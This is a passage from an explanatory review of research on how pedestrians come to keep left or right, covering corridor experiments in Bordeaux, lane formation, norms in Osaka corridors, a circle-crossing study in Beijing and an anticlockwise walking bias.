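Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations. Two people who meet on a pavement face the same choice between left and right as the simulated cars, and in most places no law requires either side. Pedestrians are therefore a good test of whether real learners form side conventions. But nearly every adult has already passed thousands of people, so researchers usually observe the habit long after it formed.

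### Meetings in a hospital corridor

For *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (2009), Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues filmed 40 people aged 18 to 30 in a hospital corridor 7.88 metres long and 1.75 metres wide in Bordeaux. The participants walked back and forth alone, then past a person standing in the middle, then past another participant coming the other way. In the last condition, both walkers started on a signal so that they always met near the centre. The researchers reconstructed 90 trajectories of people walking alone, 148 of people passing someone standing still and 123 of people passing another walker.

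To isolate the effect of the other person, Moussaïd and colleagues subtracted the acceleration of someone walking alone and an estimate of the effect of the walls. When the other person was more than about 25 centimetres to one side, walkers kept their speed and only changed direction. When the other person was straight ahead, walkers slowed down markedly. The researchers call this central area the decision zone, because a walker has to choose a side when someone is in it.

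Walkers slightly preferred to pass a standing person on the right. The preference was significantly stronger when both people were moving, but this need not involve any learning. Suppose that each walker goes right with probability p, and that they try again whenever their choices don't match. They eventually pass on the right with probability

p² / [p² + (1 − p)²]

Suppose two people walking towards each other each step to their own right with probability p, independently of each other. They can pass only if both choose the same side. The share of these matches that are on the right is p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which is about 0.60 when p = 0.55 and 0.69 when p = 0.6. When p is above 0.5, the majority for the right is therefore larger among matches than among individual choices.

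Moussaïd and colleagues reproduced both preferences in a simulation by slightly tilting the angle at which each walker perceives the other. With their fitted values and a walking speed of 1.3 metres per second, the tilt is about 0.4° for a standing person and 0.6° for an oncoming one. A tilt this small can matter because a walker must pass on one side or the other. But in their formula, the tilt grows with the speed at which two people approach each other, so we can't tell from the good fit how much of the stronger preference comes from mutual adjustment.

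Each pair met up to 20 times, so researchers could directly test the idea behind the 50 cars by checking whether pairs that happened to pass on the left at their first meeting kept doing so. But the published analysis pools the meetings and doesn't follow pairs over time.

### Lanes with and without a side rule

The same researchers filmed a shopping street in Bordeaux from above for 30 minutes and tracked 2,670 pedestrians. The crowd formed two lanes, with most people on the right relative to their direction of travel. The simulation produced a similar pattern for two-way traffic, except at low density, when people spread almost evenly across the street. They also spread evenly when everyone walked the same way. In the model, then, people end up on the right because they meet others coming toward them.

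Real walkers may also keep right even when they meet nobody. *Asymmetric pedestrian dynamics on a staircase landing from continuous measurements* (2015) recorded this on a landing at Eindhoven University of Technology. The paper suggests that the limited view near the stairs probably strengthens this tendency, since keeping right prevents a collision with someone who isn't yet visible. Pal and colleagues' simulated cars likewise kept to lanes more consistently when their sensors missed part of the scene.

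Lanes alone are not evidence of a side convention, because they can form without one. Moussaïd, Garnier and colleagues (2009) explain how in *Collective information processing and pattern formation in swarms, flocks and crowds*. People who meet head-on move aside. Once they are walking behind someone going the same way, they no longer need to move aside, so they stay there. This process requires no memory and favours neither side, so a crowd without a convention could form lanes on the left one day and on the right the next.

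Mathematicians at the University of Bath published a theory of how pedestrians form lanes in *Science* in 2023 and tested it with volunteers crossing an arena. The volunteers' lanes were straight or followed curves such as parabolas and ellipses, depending on where the entrances and exits were. The volunteers didn't know they had formed lanes.

When the researchers told the volunteers to pass on the right, the lanes tilted and people slowed down, probably because each pass pushed them off course. If one group is heading north and the other south, passing on the right shifts northbound walkers east and southbound walkers west. Both groups then move along lines that run from southwest to northeast. In a street, the buildings limit this drift, and each group ends up along its own right-hand side. A rule that helps two people pass can therefore slow down a crowd in an open space, an effect that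 the payoff table for two drivers leaves out.

Lanes also depend on people walking in roughly opposite directions. Bacik, Sobota and colleagues (2025), in *Order–disorder transition in multidirectional crowds*, found that order breaks down once walking directions vary by a predictable amount, and that people then move less efficiently. Andrejić and Vanchurin's cars had random destinations on an open plane, so their traffic probably resembled a busy square more than a street. According to Physics World's *Scientists explain why people in crowds sometimes form orderly lanes*, the lane theory also applies only below a certain density, because tightly packed lanes can jam.

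### Why regions might settle on different sides

Moussaïd, Garnier and colleagues suggest that people acquire a side preference by repeating the side on which they have passed others successfully, much as Yanagisawa's particles keep theirs. Lanes can form within a single crowd, but acquiring a side preference takes many meetings over a much longer period.

Since neither side has an advantage at the start, different regions should settle on different sides. Reports of walking habits fit this prediction and suggest that walkers don't simply copy drivers:

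| Place | Side drivers keep to | Side walkers reportedly prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Continental Europe | Right | Right |
| London | Left | Right |
| Japan | Left | Left |

London is the most informative case because its walkers and drivers prefer opposite sides. But the review's evidence for London is a photograph of one crowd, and accounts of some other places conflict. The review reports that Koreans walk on the left, for example, while a 2013 study found that more Koreans preferred the right. A systematic count in many cities would be much stronger evidence.

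The origin of a preference is even harder to observe than its direction. Moussaïd and colleagues point out that once a region has a convention, newcomers learn it by imitation, so nobody has to break the symmetry again. They suggest studying young children, or densely populated places that are hard to reach and have no car traffic.

### Keeping left in Osaka

In *A Microscopic "Social Norm" Model*, Zanlungo, Ikeda and Kanda (2012) used laser sensors to track people for about six hours in three underground corridors in Osaka, Japan. In all three, people walking in each direction kept mostly to their own left. They walked faster near the middle and tended to overtake on the right.

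Helbing's equation predicts no preferred side for overtaking, but its assumption that either side works equally well may not hold in a corridor. If slower people keep close to the left wall, or move left to let others through, there is more room to overtake on their right.

Zanlungo and colleagues then added side rules to two standard models of walking. In one version, people went left both to avoid oncoming walkers and to overtake. In another, each walker expected others to drift to their own left, so walkers went left to avoid oncoming people and overtook slower people on the right. The table shows how far the best version of each model was from the observed densities and speeds, so lower scores are better.

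| Model | No side rule | Avoid and overtake on the left | Avoid on the left, overtake on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptical Specification | 0.070 | 0.059 | 0.044 |
| Collision Prediction | 0.064 | 0.037 | 0.031 |

A side rule adds an adjustable number to the model, which makes a good fit easier. Comparing the last two columns avoids this problem because both rules add one such number. The rule that also reproduces overtaking correctly fits better. But Zanlungo and colleagues gave every simulated walker the rule from the start, so their results support the existence of a shared norm in Osaka but don't show how people acquired it.

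Japanese walkers show a weaker preference when they pass an object. In *Experimental study on the evading behavior of individual pedestrians* (2019), 32 people passed each of four boxes in a corridor. Depending on the box, 17 to 20 of them (53% to 63%) turned left. If everyone had tossed a coin, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 would occur about one time in five. As in Bordeaux, people may have little reason to use a convention when the obstacle doesn't move.

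### Crossing a circle in Beijing

If the models are right, keeping to the more common side should also save time. Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Go left or right?* with 64 people at a university in Beijing. Groups of 8 to 64 people stood evenly spaced around a circle with a radius of 5 or 10 metres, and each person had to walk to the opposite point as fast as possible. Everyone's shortest route went through the centre, so most people had to go around the crowd that formed there.

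Across 960 crossings, people went around on the right 68.75% of the time. Those who went right were significantly faster in four of the eight combinations of circle and group size, with no significant difference in the other four. This supports the assumption that the more common side works better, at least in some conditions.

Individuals had their own habits. Five people always went right and one always went left, over an average of 15 crossings each. If everyone had independently gone right with the same probability of 68.75%, we would expect about 0.2 people to go right every time. The researchers found no significant effect of gender or height. Only three participants were left-handed, too few to say much about handedness.

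Many people seemed to choose a side early, before they were close to the crowd in the middle. After one metre, between 70% and 78% were on the side they would use for most of the crossing. Xiao and colleagues suggest that up to this many had already decided, but people who hadn't decided would be on their eventual side about half the time by chance. Allowing for this, roughly 40% to 55% had decided within the first metre.

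Xiao and colleagues published each person's choice at each crossing, but they didn't test whether people learned from earlier crossings. Researchers could use the trajectories to check whether someone who lost time on the left was more likely to go right at the next crossing.

### A tendency to walk anticlockwise

The people in the Beijing results may have been following a habit of keeping right, or they may prefer to circle anticlockwise. Either could produce the same path. For example, someone who starts at the southern edge of the circle, walks north and keeps right around the centre will pass to the east of it, which takes them anticlockwise.

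In *Spontaneous emergence of counterclockwise vortex motion in assemblies of pedestrians*, groups of 12, 18 and 24 people who roamed freely around a rectangular enclosure tended to rotate anticlockwise. The researchers noticed this preference by accident during experiments on social distancing. They first suspected a flaw in their set-up but found none.

Echeverría-Huarte, Feliciani and colleagues (2026), in *Individual locomotor bias drives counterclockwise motion in pedestrian crowds*, tested whether dodging habits cause this rotation by running experiments in Spain and Japan, where people usually dodge to opposite sides. Groups rotated anticlockwise in both countries. A habit of keeping right could explain the result in Spain, because someone who walks with the wall on their right circles anticlockwise, but the opposite habit in Japan should have made groups there rotate clockwise.

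The researchers scored each person from −1 (circling clockwise around the centre) to +1 (circling anticlockwise), with 0 for walking straight towards or away from the centre. Groups other than young children averaged about 0.2 to 0.25. An average of 0.2 could mean, for example, that 40% of people circle anticlockwise, 20% circle clockwise and the rest do neither consistently.

The tendency also appeared among 107 teenagers in an open schoolyard of about 50 by 60 metres, so it doesn't depend on nearby walls. It also appeared in people walking alone. The researchers found no significant effect of handedness, dominant foot or dominant eye, but with only 14 left-handed and 18 left-footed people, they could have missed a small one. Covering the right eye of 49 people with a patch made no significant difference either.

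A survey found no sign that people thought they were supposed to walk anticlockwise. Their answers leaned slightly towards clockwise, if anything, according to *People show a natural tendency to walk to the left* (2026), a statement from UC3M, a Madrid university that took part. The cause of the anticlockwise tendency is still unknown. Smithsonian magazine's *Researchers Accidentally Discover That Humans Prefer to Turn Counterclockwise* reports that the tendency was somewhat stronger in younger people.

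Echeverría-Huarte and colleagues reproduced the distribution of scores in groups by combining the scores of people who had walked alone. In larger groups, the average score stayed about the same but varied less from group to group. With the 40%, 20% and 40% in the example above, about 13% of groups of 12 would rotate clockwise overall by chance, but fewer than 1% of groups of 107 would. If people were adjusting to the majority, as they do with a convention, the average score should be higher in groups than among people walking alone.

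Nursery school children did rise well above it, averaging more than 0.7 as they ran around a room while a teacher played the piano and gave no instructions about direction. The researchers think the children copied one another. If so, imitation turned a weak individual tendency into something close to a shared rule. However, the children were all running the same way round and did not have to pass oncoming traffic.

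### Circling and passing

The tendency to circle might have little to do with which side people pass on. One of the paper's reviewers doubted that free roaming and deliberate two-way walking break symmetry in the same way. Echeverría-Huarte and colleagues agreed and cut most of their discussion of lanes. They also dropped "universal" from their title after another reviewer objected that an average of about 0.2 shows a statistical tendency, not a universal trait.

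It isn't clear which passing side the tendency to walk anticlockwise would favour. Walking anticlockwise around a circle means constantly turning left, so if people simply prefer to turn left, they should step left when they meet someone and so keep left. But two people who keep right each go half a turn anticlockwise around the other (a winding number of +1/2), so if people prefer to go anticlockwise around whatever is in their way, they should keep right. Neither preference can explain why people in Spain and Japan reportedly pass on different sides, because both countries share the tendency.

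A bodily tendency towards one side could still influence how a convention begins. Suppose it gives each person a 52% chance of initially choosing that side, and the side with the early majority becomes the convention. The favoured side would win in about 66% of isolated villages of 100 people, but almost always in towns of 10,000. Regional differences could therefore survive a small shared bias if conventions began in small groups and then spread. Once a large majority in a region keeps to one side, anyone with a bodily tendency towards the other has a strong reason to suppress it.

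Several experiments could separate the two influences:

- **Repeat the circle experiment in Japan.** If people follow their passing convention, most should go around the centre on the left, which is clockwise. If the bodily tendency is stronger, most should go around on the right, as in Beijing.
- **Test the same people alone and in meetings.** In Japan, above 85% of participants turned the same way in all three of the researchers' turning tests, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. If bodily tendencies affect passing, people who consistently turn left should pass on a different side more often than their neighbours who turn right.
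- **Follow people who move between regions.** A learned passing side should change with experience of the new place, while a bodily tendency to circle should stay much the same.

Researchers could also test learning by having volunteers meet a series of actors who all keep to the side opposite the local custom. If people repeat what works, the volunteers should start keeping to that side too after enough meetings. Testing them afterwards with strangers would show whether they had formed a new habit or only adapted to the actors.
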